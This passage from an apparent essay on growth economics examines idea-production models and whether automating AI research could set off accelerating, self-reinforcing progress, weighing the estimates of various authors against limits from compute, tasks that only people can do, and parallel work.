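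Moving more people into research could still raise income a great deal. Jones writes of "finding new Einsteins" among the many talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do research, and among women, whom barriers have kept out of invention. Under his cube-root assumption, ten times as many researchers would eventually raise income per person to about 2.2 times its former level, less the output those people would otherwise have produced. But a society can't repeat the tenfold increase once more than a tenth of its people do research.

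How long such a boost lasts depends on *β*. Suppose extra research has raised the growth of ideas to 2 percent a year in an economy whose long-run rate is 1 percent. Growth falls halfway back to the long-run rate within 14 years if *β* = 3, but takes about 200 years to do so if *β* = 0.2, the value Jones reports for computer chips. So in a field where ideas become harder to find only slowly, a level effect can look like a permanent change for several lifetimes.

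Schooling has the clearest limit, because lifespans limit how many years people can spend in school. Average schooling in the United States rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raised a worker's output by about 5 to 7 percent. The share of young people who finish high school or college has changed little since the 1990s.

A researcher's skill might also grow without limit if each generation learned faster than the last, as the economist Robert Lucas assumed in a well-known 1988 model. Jones points out that a child whose parents are twice as skilled would then have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and he finds essentially no evidence for this. If it were true, countries that educate their people more would have permanently faster growth, and growth in the United States would have sped up as schooling spread, but it did not.

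### What machines in research can add

A constant rate of growth needs something that increases in proportion to its own amount. In Jones's model, that something is people, because a population twice as large adds twice as many people. In Romer's model, it is ideas. Machines come close because their output can be used to make more machines, but without new ideas each extra machine adds less than the last. In Growiec's model, ideas and machines together could sustain growth that neither could sustain alone.

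Romer left machinery out of research altogether, to keep the algebra manageable. *Industry 4.0?* puts it in, on the grounds that research needs physical action and instructions just as baking does. If machines do the physical work and at least one essential part of the thinking still needs a person, the equation for new ideas comes, in the long run, to roughly

$$\dot A=\Phi\left(K,\;A^{\varphi}hN\right).$$

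*Φ* has the same properties as the production function *F*, so machines and instructions are complements in research too. The exponent *φ* describes the spillover, which is how much existing ideas help researchers. If the stock of ideas doubles, the instructions each researcher supplies double when *φ* = 1, stay the same when *φ* = 0, and fall to a quarter when *φ* = −2.

Suppose a bakery company knows 100 recipes. To find another, the staff must plan a trial and the test kitchen must run it. At first the staff can plan 5 trials a year and the kitchen can run 5, and each trial yields a recipe, so the stock of recipes grows by 5 percent a year. The table shows what happens once the company knows 200 recipes with the same staff.

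| Spillover and kitchen | Trials the staff can plan | Trials the kitchen can run | New recipes a year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *φ* = 1, kitchen doubled | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| *φ* = 1, kitchen unchanged | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5% |
| *φ* = 0, kitchen doubled | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5% |
| *φ* = −2, kitchen doubled | 1.25 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.6% |

In the first row, growth can continue at 5 percent with a staff of constant size. More recipes bring in more income, which pays for a larger kitchen with room for the additional trials that the better-informed staff can plan. This is the "dual growth engine" of *Industry 4.0?*, and it explains Growiec's scenario of balanced growth with a constant population.

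The second row shows why the same model stagnates without research machinery. The staff know more and plan more trials, but the kitchen can't run the extra ones. The company keeps finding 5 recipes a year, which is a smaller percentage of its total each year.

In the last two rows the kitchen has room to spare and the staff are the limit. The number of new ideas then depends on *A^φ hN* alone, and since *h* is constant, the equation becomes

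$$\dot A\approx \text{constant}\times N A^{\varphi}.$$

This is Jones's equation with *λ* = 1 and *φ* = 1 − *β*. The idea equation in *The End of Economic Growth?* requires *β* to be above zero, so *φ* is below 1 here. Growiec's result requires *φ* to be 1 or more. The disagreement over whether a fixed population can sustain growth is therefore about the size of the spillover, *φ*. Growiec's result also requires machinery, but machinery is not enough if research productivity rises less than in proportion to the stock of ideas.

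Growiec's condition is less delicate than Romer's when the spillover is stronger than exactly proportional. Growth then explodes in Romer's equation, but in Growiec's, people only end up with more plans than the equipment can carry out, so the supply of equipment keeps growth steady.

### How strong the spillover would have to be

If machines can partly make up for a lack of researchers, a weaker spillover is enough. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, study a model of this kind, in which part of each year's output pays for research. Economic growth then raises research budgets, and this offsets some of the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple version of their model, where ideas raise the productivity of labor and researchers do not duplicate each other's work, long-run growth of ideas is

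$$g=\frac{n}{\beta-m}.$$

Here *m* is the percentage by which research output rises when its budget rises by 1 percent. With *β* = 3.1, *n* = 1 percent and *m* = 1/3, ideas grow by 0.36 percent a year instead of the 0.32 percent in Jones's calculation. Without population growth the rate is still zero, unless *β* equals *m*, in which case the formula breaks down and steady growth becomes possible. Budgets thus reduce the spillover needed for steady growth without population growth, but a *β* of 3 is still far above 1/3.

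Nor can equipment replace researchers as easily as this formula assumes. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an elasticity of substitution between research equipment and research staff of 0.7 to 0.8, using US data from 1968 to 2019, which makes the two complements. Under the equal-weight formula used earlier for machines and instructions, unlimited equipment could give a fixed research staff a one-time gain, raising its output to between 5 and 16 times its starting level, depending on the elasticity.

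The best evidence in Growiec's favor comes from an earlier version of the same study, *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2022). Once it counted research equipment separately, it found that the productivity of research staff rose by about 1 percent a year. In Jones's accounting, ideas also grow by about 1 percent a year. Together, the two figures suggest that researchers' productivity rises roughly in proportion to the stock of ideas, as Growiec's model requires.

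But the comparison is weak evidence, because Jones measures ideas by the percentage gain in the economy's productivity, whereas the 2023 version of the study counts patent applications. If the average patent now adds a smaller percentage to productivity than it used to, researchers could file more patents each year while growth slowed. An upward trend also doesn't show that the stock of ideas caused it. The estimate of 3 for *β*, which would put *φ* at −2, measures what matters for incomes but leaves out the separate role of equipment.

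Even if the spillover is strong enough, Growiec's mechanism works only if the population does not shrink. As long as some essential task requires a person, output can't exceed a fixed multiple of *AhN*. If the number of workers falls by 1 percent a year, the output available per existing idea and the research equipment it can pay for eventually fall too. The growth rate of ideas then falls toward zero, much as it does in Jones's model of a shrinking population.

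Non-rival ideas therefore loosen the limit that human thinking sets on growth, because a fixed number of people can direct more and more machinery. They remove the limit only if producing new ideas stops depending on the number of people. Better equipment for human researchers does not achieve that, so machines would have to do the research themselves.

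## What happens in the models when research itself is automated

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026) quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and works out the mathematics of such feedback loops.

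Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because the gains can shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor designs one that is 5 percent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. Progress accelerates only if each round raises research ability more than it raises the difficulty of the next round.

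### When a loop speeds up

Jones's equation for new ideas makes this comparison exact:

$$\dot A=R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

In models of AI research, *A* is the quality of the AI software and *R* is the research effort. As before, *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how fast ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them there are. Once machines do all of it, *R* depends on *A*. If a laboratory's compute is fixed and a better program lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, research effort doubles. Replacing *R* with *kA*, where *k* is a constant, and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of AI software:

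$$g=\frac{\dot A}{A}=c\,A^{\lambda-\beta},\qquad c=k^{\lambda}.$$

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power *λ* − *β*. Progress therefore speeds up only if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

The same ratio appeared in Jones's result for human researchers, where ideas grow in the long run at *r* times the growth rate of the research staff. It is the number of times the stock of ideas doubles when research effort doubles. An automated loop has to produce those doublings of effort itself instead of relying on population growth. The table shows the time between doublings of AI software if the first doubling takes a year and *λ* = 1.

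| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | Growth rate falls toward zero |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Growth rate stays constant |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | Infinity after 41 months |

AI software keeps improving when *r* is below 1, but ever more slowly. If AI research were as hard as research in the US economy as a whole, where *r* is about a third by Jones's figures, each doubling would take four times as long as the last. A loop through AI software alone therefore accelerates only if AI research is much more fruitful than research in most fields, and the available estimates suggest that it is.

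The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, and *λ* − *β* determines how quickly it does so. With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, *r* is still 2, but each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the one before, compared with 71 percent in the table.

Replacing *R* with *kA* is sound when better software means running more copies of the same researcher. But some improvements produce a more capable system, and modelers then have to decide how many ordinary researchers it is worth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, assume that this number rises in proportion to *A* and call the assumption potentially questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would count for more than the equation allows. Ord writes that the equation really describes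 an explosion in the amount of labor. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How soon progress could be ten times faster

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, put numbers into the loop equation. They take *λ* as 1.40 and *β* as 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, so *λ* − *β* is 0.39. Each doubling of AI software then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Recent trends suggest 4.5 months for the first. The second would take 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. The time for all nine is

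$$4.5\times\frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76}\approx 17\ \text{months}.$$

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data, and it depends heavily on *λ* being 1.40. A *λ* above 1 means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. At 1.40, twice as many researchers produce about 2.6 times as much. Growth theorists usually assume that *λ* is below 1. With the same *r*, setting *λ* to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Setting it to 0.6, a value that appears in other models of AI research, lengthens them to about three years, which would give society about twice as long to notice the acceleration. The acceleration still occurs in both cases because *r* is unchanged.

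The starting point, however, is cautious. It assumes that the automated workforce does only as much research as the present staff, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today. Chan and colleagues expect the workforce to do far more. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens per task on research tasks that take a person up to a working day. That implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. If AI systems reached expert level without becoming more expensive to run, progress would jump at once, before the feedback loop had added anything.

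### A simulation with an initial jump and a ceiling

*r* also cannot stay above 1 forever, because software cannot keep reducing the compute needed to match a top expert's thinking indefinitely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate software progress with this limit and a sudden increase in research labor. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labor rises 900-fold. The company's compute then stays fixed. They run the simulation many times, drawing three main parameters from wide ranges.

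| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of progress in AI software | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of AI software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A simple formula for research gives an initial speed-up of 15. In the formula, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by only 2.8, because they duplicate work and share the same computers, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Answers from five AI researchers implied a speed-up of between 10 and 28, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median estimate of 8 because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements already.

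The estimated distance to the limits is largely guesswork. It starts from a comparison with the brain, which seems to learn with about a ten-thousandth of the computation that such an AI system is expected to need in training. It then adds generous allowances for data and learning methods better than the brain's. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as AI software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

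In about 60 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years do. Within four months, the same amounts of progress happen in about 40 and 10 percent of runs. A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent overall rate, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to growth in compute. Fitting three years of it into one year through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI.

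Most of the speed-up in the median case comes from the initial jump. With *r* at 1.2 and a typical penalty for parallel work, each doubling at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. Once AI software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, *r* has dropped to 1 and progress begins to slow. By then the loop has raised the pace by less than half, while having 900 times as much labor raised it eightfold. This case resembles a large one-time rise in the rate of progress much more than Good's explosion. Self-sustaining acceleration matters only in the runs that start with a higher *r*.

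The 60 percent should not carry much weight as a probability, and Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in the specific numbers. They also estimate about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at all after the jump, but that follows almost directly from the range they chose for *r*, about 58 percent of which lies above 1 on the scale they used. The broad result is more robust, since it held when they modeled a gradual build-up to full automation and when they allowed for the time needed to train each new system from scratch.

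### Why no laboratory reaches infinity

If there is no ceiling and *r* is above 1, the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord knows of nobody in the field who expects this to happen. A curve that heads for infinity can still fit the early part of a process that something later stops, just as an exponential curve can describe a population's early growth very well even though the population later runs out of food. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

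Ord also gives a reason to doubt the date that holds even if there is no limit to how good AI can become. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to finish one system before that system can work on the next. He calls the time from one system to the next the generation time. Suppose it is three months, and each generation squares the quality of the last. Starting from 2, quality reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 by the end of the first year. The growth rate rises without limit, but quality is finite on every date because only finitely many generations fit before it.

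Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. A 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff has this property. Suppose AI systems take over making faster chips, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. If the generation time shrinks like this, the gain per generation hardly matters, and adding the same fixed amount each time is enough to reach infinity.

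Training a leading AI system can take three months or more, so Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He concludes that, by default, we should expect a strong loop to produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. That still allows very fast progress. When a model "explodes", the period of accelerating growth is informative, but the date on which it reaches infinity means little.

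### Loops that run through chips and the rest of the economy

AI software is only one of the things that automated researchers could improve. They could also design better chips, and they could make the economy richer, which would pay for more computers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show how much difference this last route makes. In their simplest model, machines do all the work, and output is

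$$Y=A\,K^{b}.$$

Part of the output pays for new machines and part pays for research. If the owners double both the machines and the research effort, the machines alone contribute *b* doublings of output and the new ideas contribute *r* doublings. Growth is explosive if

$$b+r>1,$$

because output then more than doubles and can pay for more than another doubling of everything.

For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use an *r* of 0.32, which corresponds to the *β* of about 3 in Jones's work. The exponent *b* then only has to exceed 0.68. Its natural value is 1, since twice as many ovens, computers and buildings should produce twice as much bread from the same recipes. So even if ideas are hard enough to find that growth stops with a fixed number of researchers, this is no obstacle once machines do every job. Twice as many machines can already build twice as many new machines,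 and any contribution from ideas adds to that.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine all these routes and allow machines to do only some of the tasks in each. Progress in one field of research makes researchers in other fields more productive. A better chip, for example, runs more automated researchers whether they work on AI software, on the next chip or on new medicines. Growth is explosive if

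$$f_Y+\frac{f_S}{\beta_S}+\frac{f_H}{\beta_H}+\frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\beta_A}>1.$$

Each *f* is the share of tasks that machines do: *f*<sub>Y</sub> in the production of goods and services, *f*<sub>S</sub> in research on AI software, *f*<sub>H</sub> in research on chips, and *f*<sub>A</sub> in research on all other technology. Each field has its own *β*, and 1/*β* serves the same role as *r* in that field. The share of ordinary capital in production is *α*.

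The condition concerns how much further the amount of work that AI systems do eventually rises as a result of an initial 1 percent increase.

- Research on AI software gets *f*<sub>S</sub> percent more effort, which makes the software *f*<sub>S</sub>/*β*<sub>S</sub> percent better.
- Chips improve by *f*<sub>H</sub>/*β*<sub>H</sub> percent in the same way.
- Output rises by *f*<sub>Y</sub> percent once factories and other equipment have caught up, and this pays for that many more computers.
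- Other technology improves by *f*<sub>A</sub>/*β*<sub>A</sub> percent. This raises output by somewhat more, because a richer economy also builds more ordinary machinery, and dividing by 1 − *α* accounts for that.

If the four add up to more than 1 percent, each increase leads to a larger one. Davidson and colleagues find that this can happen at surprisingly low levels of automation.

| Where machines do part of the work | Share of tasks above which growth is explosive |
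|---|---|
| Production and all research | 13% |
| Research on AI software and on chips | 17% |
| Research on chips alone | 20% |
| Research on AI software alone | 100%, and then only on the border |

These thresholds imply a *β* of 1 for AI software and 0.2 for chips, and they are consistent with a *β* of about 3 for other technology. Chips dominate the result because each percentage point of automation in chip research counts five times as much as a point in AI software research. AI software alone is at what economists call a knife-edge. Even full automation brings the sum to exactly 1, where growth is steady, and a slight change in *β* would move the sum above or below 1. In the example from Chan and colleagues, *r* is about 1.4, which makes growth explosive.

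Growth can accelerate very slowly even after automation crosses a threshold. Suppose machines do 21 percent of the tasks in chip research, nothing else is automated, and the number of human researchers stays the same. Each doubling of chip quality then raises the growth rate by only 0.7 percent. If the first doubling takes two years, the growth rate takes about 145 years to double, and chips would by then have to be 10<sup>30</sup> times as good. Physical limits would stop the improvement long before the acceleration became noticeable.

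Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case well above the threshold. Machines do all the research on AI software and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else, and the model's other numbers follow recent trends in AI progress. The model reaches infinity within six years. With the values of *β* given above, the sum is about 1.3, of which AI software contributes 1. Because the 5 percent elsewhere contributes the other 0.3, the contribution from AI software could drop to about 0.7 before the explosion disappeared.

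The formula assumes that tasks still needing a person limit growth only mildly. In it, partial automation has a lasting effect on growth, which is possible only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at least 1. At a lower elasticity, the tasks left to people would eventually cap the gains, as the dough check did in the bakery. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

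### Better chips as capital or as ideas

In Growiec's baseline model, machines also do the research, yet growth ends up fast but steady. Ideas in this model improve only the instructions, so once those are abundant, only more hardware can raise output. Hardware also limits research, because a given stock of it can produce at most a certain number of new ideas a year, however good the AI software is. With compute fixed, ideas would arrive at a constant yearly rate at best, which is a falling percentage of a growing stock. The software-only explosion in the earlier models therefore cannot last in this one.

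Steady growth can still be very fast. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how fast output would grow with no new ideas and constant computer prices. They estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the hardware to do one person's work would cost about $15,000. With hardware at that price, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if people saved a fifth of their income. For comparison, the average US worker relies on more than $400,000 of capital. They also call this growth "explosive", a word they use for any growth above 30 percent a year, whether or not it accelerates. Their estimate supports Growiec's 20 to 30 percent better than the past growth of compute does, although it assumes brain-like efficiency and machines that can do every job.

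Growiec and Prettner add that automating research alone would be enough for growth about ten times as fast, even if production still needed people. By the equations in *Hardware and Software*, this growth lasts only if *r* is at least 1 and fades if it is lower. As long as people are essential in production, hardware cannot outgrow ideas for long, because ideas let each worker direct more of it. The number of automated researchers then grows in proportion to the stock of ideas. The loop equation has the same threshold, but here an *r* above 1 yields steady growth because hardware limits it.

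Growth is steady in the baseline because a unit of reinvested output is assumed to always buy the same amount of hardware. In the earlier example, reinvestment added 10 percent to the hardware each year and wear removed 5 percent, so the growth rate, *sa* − *δ*, was 5 percent. If better designs let each unit of output buy *q* units of hardware, the growth rate becomes *qsa* − *δ*.

| Hardware bought by one unit of output (*q*) | Growth per year |
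|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 8 | 75% |

One improvement in hardware permanently raises the growth rate. If automated research keeps producing them, the rate keeps rising. (All kinds of hardware have to improve for this to work, because a bakery with better computers and the same ovens soon runs out of ovens.)

Growiec and colleagues agree that unlimited progress of this kind would make growth explosive, but they leave it out of their model because thermodynamics rules out endless gains in efficiency. They also argue that a better chip is still a rival good that somebody has to make, so they count its higher quality as a larger quantity of capital, as most recent work on investment does.

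The accounting argument does not remove the feedback loop. Each chip is rival, but its design is nonrival, like the hard-disk design in Romer's example. Growiec and colleagues agree that blueprints of physical objects belong to the stock of ideas, so their model counts the blueprint as an idea and the improvement it brings as capital. An economist may classify them that way, but the equation for capital then has to include the rise in *q*, which comes from research. The loop disappears only if chips stop improving or if automating chip research does not speed up their improvement.

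The thermodynamic argument is better, but it shows only that the acceleration must eventually end, and growth could still accelerate before then. Chan and colleagues likewise say that physical limits must eventually bring *r* below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible first. An eightfold improvement is tiny compared with the trillionfold gain in the energy efficiency of computing so far, yet in the table it raises growth from 5 to 75 percent a year. The two kinds of model may therefore describe successive stages of the same process, with growth accelerating while hardware improves and then settling at a higher, constant rate when *q* reaches its limit.

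Growiec and Prettner come close to this view. They rule out infinite output in finite time but accept that AI could bring breakthroughs in energy or computing that push chip progress beyond its historical pace. They keep the historical pace as their baseline because they find such breakthroughs too speculative. Better software could also raise growth sooner than better chips could. A company can start using an improved program almost immediately, whereas Chan and colleagues point out that better chips typically have to wait for years of manufacturing and construction.

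## What could stall the loop in theory

The equation for the loop through AI software assumes that making the AI software twice as good always doubles research effort, with the same computers and staff. Most theoretical objections are that something else in research stays scarce, so research effort eventually stops rising however good the AI software becomes.

Any fixed ceiling on research effort eventually ends the acceleration. Suppose effort can rise to *M* times its starting level and no further. By Jones's equation, progress becomes at most *M<sup>λ</sup>* times as fast. It then slows as ideas become harder to find, and returns to its original pace when the AI software is *M<sup>r</sup>* times as good as at the start. If *r* is 1 and *M* is 4, that happens after a fourfold improvement, or about a year's progress at recent rates. If *M* is 10,000, it happens after a 10,000-fold improvement,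 or five to eight years' progress at those rates. How high the ceiling is, and whether better AI raises it, therefore matter as much as whether there is one.

### Tasks that only people can do

In a passage that appears in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They add that this can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. For example, a laboratory whose machines write code instantly must still wait for a person to decide which experiment to run. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

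How much the remaining human tasks hold back research depends on how many there are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) analyzes this with a model that divides AI research into many tasks. The ordinary loop equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In a model with separate tasks, no number of weak researchers can make up for a task that none of them can do.

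Let *L* be the number of human researchers and *α* the share of tasks that machines can do (not the share of capital, as in the earlier formula). The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution *σ* below 1. Now give the laboratory unlimited compute. The researchers leave the automated tasks to the machines and concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − *α*) units of effort. The formula for complements raises the effort on each task to the power *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, averages the results and raises the average to the power 1/*ρ*. Since *ρ* is negative, tasks with unlimited effort add nothing to the average, and only the human tasks count:

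$$R_{\max}=\left[(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}=L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

The bakery in which only people could judge the dough was a case of this formula. Half the steps needed a person, and the caps of 200 and 400 orders were two and four times what 100 people could supply alone. The table gives the ceiling for other shares, as a multiple of what the researchers could do without machines. Its last column replaces unlimited compute with 900 times as much machine labor as human labor, the increase imagined in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

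| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling at *σ* = 0 | Ceiling at *σ* = 0.5 | Research at *σ* = 0.5 with 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 841 |

With half the tasks automated, nearly all the extra labor is wasted. With 99 percent automated, the laboratory can use almost all of it, and the scarce input is machine labor rather than people. The last one percent of tasks can therefore limit the laboratory severely or hardly at all, depending on the elasticity and the amount of machine labor.

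The main reply is that the ceiling rises as AI improves, because AI can do more of the tasks and the people who did them can join the others on the remaining tasks. Tadepalli shows that progress accelerates without limit if both the ceiling and the machine labor supplied by the fixed stock of computers more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. At *σ* = 0.5, the ceiling doubles whenever the human share of tasks shrinks by 29 percent, for example from 10 percent to about 7. Machines never have to do every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking toward zero. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about bottlenecks in the economy as a whole.

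Progress on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. If AI software needs less computing power to run but takes on no new tasks, research still reaches the ceiling set by human work. The laboratory has to spread the same machine labor over more tasks if the software takes on new ones without becoming more efficient. Tadepalli compares gains in efficiency to population growth among automated researchers.

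With numbers fitted to recent AI progress, each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold and machine labor 2.1-fold, which is barely more than required for machine labor. When Tadepalli varies the inputs over plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulated cases, and the supply of machine labor is the tighter limit in 80 percent. These results suggest that human-only tasks are less likely to cause a stall than a shortage of machine labor.

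This reassuring result depends on a strong assumption. Tadepalli ranks research tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. That length has been rising quickly, so the human share shrinks quickly. But suppose that choosing a promising experiment takes an experienced researcher ten minutes and AI remains bad at it. The model would have treated that task as automated long ago, but in reality it would keep the ceiling from rising. Tadepalli also leaves out the computers needed for experiments, which many critics consider the more serious obstacle.

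### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually have to test a better way of training an AI system in a trial run, which takes compute. A laboratory that replaces 1,000 researchers with a million automated ones gets many more proposals but no more computers to test them on. Careful planning can help the laboratory learn more from each trial, but if ideas become harder to find, it also needs more trials for each advance.

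Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a number on this objection before arguing against it. It uses the equal-weight formula for two inputs, with compute in place of machines and researchers in place of instructions. The output is the speed of AI software progress, and today's level of everything is 1. If compute *K* stays at 1 and research labor *L* grows without limit, then *L<sup>ρ</sup>* shrinks to zero because *ρ* is negative, and the speed approaches

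$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0\right)^{1/\rho}=2^{-1/\rho}.$$

At *ρ* = −0.2, this limit is 2 to the fifth power, or 32. AI software would never improve more than 32 times as fast as it does now, however many automated researchers the laboratory ran and however fast they thought.

| *ρ* | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
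| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the cap set by computing for experiments is only half as high as the cap set by human-only tasks when half of the tasks are automated. People can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which doubles the effort there. Automation doesn't free up extra computers for experiments in the same way, because those computers are already running them.

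Estimates of *ρ* from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between roughly 2 and 100. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. It argued that with complementarity this strong, a loop through AI software would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

Even with a cap, progress could speed up temporarily. Suppose the cap is 32, *β* is 1, and AI software now becomes three times as good each year. If unlimited research labor arrived at once, a 32-fold improvement would take about 11 months instead of more than three years. By then, ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would be back to its earlier rate, and it would keep slowing unless the laboratory bought more computers.

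Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that the formula holds here. Economists usually estimate *ρ* from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. The loop would multiply that ratio by thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The data also cover firms with more workers, but not firms with much better or faster-thinking workers. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

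Firms may also adapt to a shortage over time. If a bakery suddenly hires 100 bakers, most have nothing to do until somebody reorganizes production to use more people and fewer ovens. Complementarity therefore tends to be weaker, with a *ρ* closer to zero, in estimates made over longer periods. People take years to reorganize production, but automated researchers might reorganize their own work in days or weeks. They could stop unpromising trials early, learn more from small ones, or pursue improvements that need few trials, such as better tools for existing systems.

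The strongest reply to the argument that fixed compute would stall the loop is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments of a given quality, so the supply of experiments grows as the software improves. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so for ten years the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size. Progress has not slowed, which counts against the possible objection that only experiments close to that size matter.

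Small trials are less useful if an idea works only on a large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point to evidence that much past progress came from such ideas. They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which capability is *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the level of the algorithms and *T* is the compute used for training. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and raising it further does nothing. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected ever more compute. With compute fixed, developers would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

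Forethought considers a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0 most likely and expects compute to have little effect in the early stages. But the effect is not so small under its own formula, in which a thousandfold increase in research labor makes progress 32 times as fast at *ρ* = 0 and only 10 times as fast at *ρ* = −0.2. Overall, it estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. This range rests largely on judgment, including the view that a maximum speedup below tenfold is implausible. Attempts to measure how well labor can replace compute in AI research have so far been inconclusive.

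### Research that cannot be divided

Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results. A bakery that doubles its bakers, ovens and flour can at least bake twice as much of the same bread, but two research teams that do the same work achieve hardly more than one. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once, so a second copy adds almost nothing.

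The exponent *λ* in Jones's equation allows for some duplication. At *λ* = 0.5, for example, 100 times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. But at any fixed *λ* above zero, adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before.

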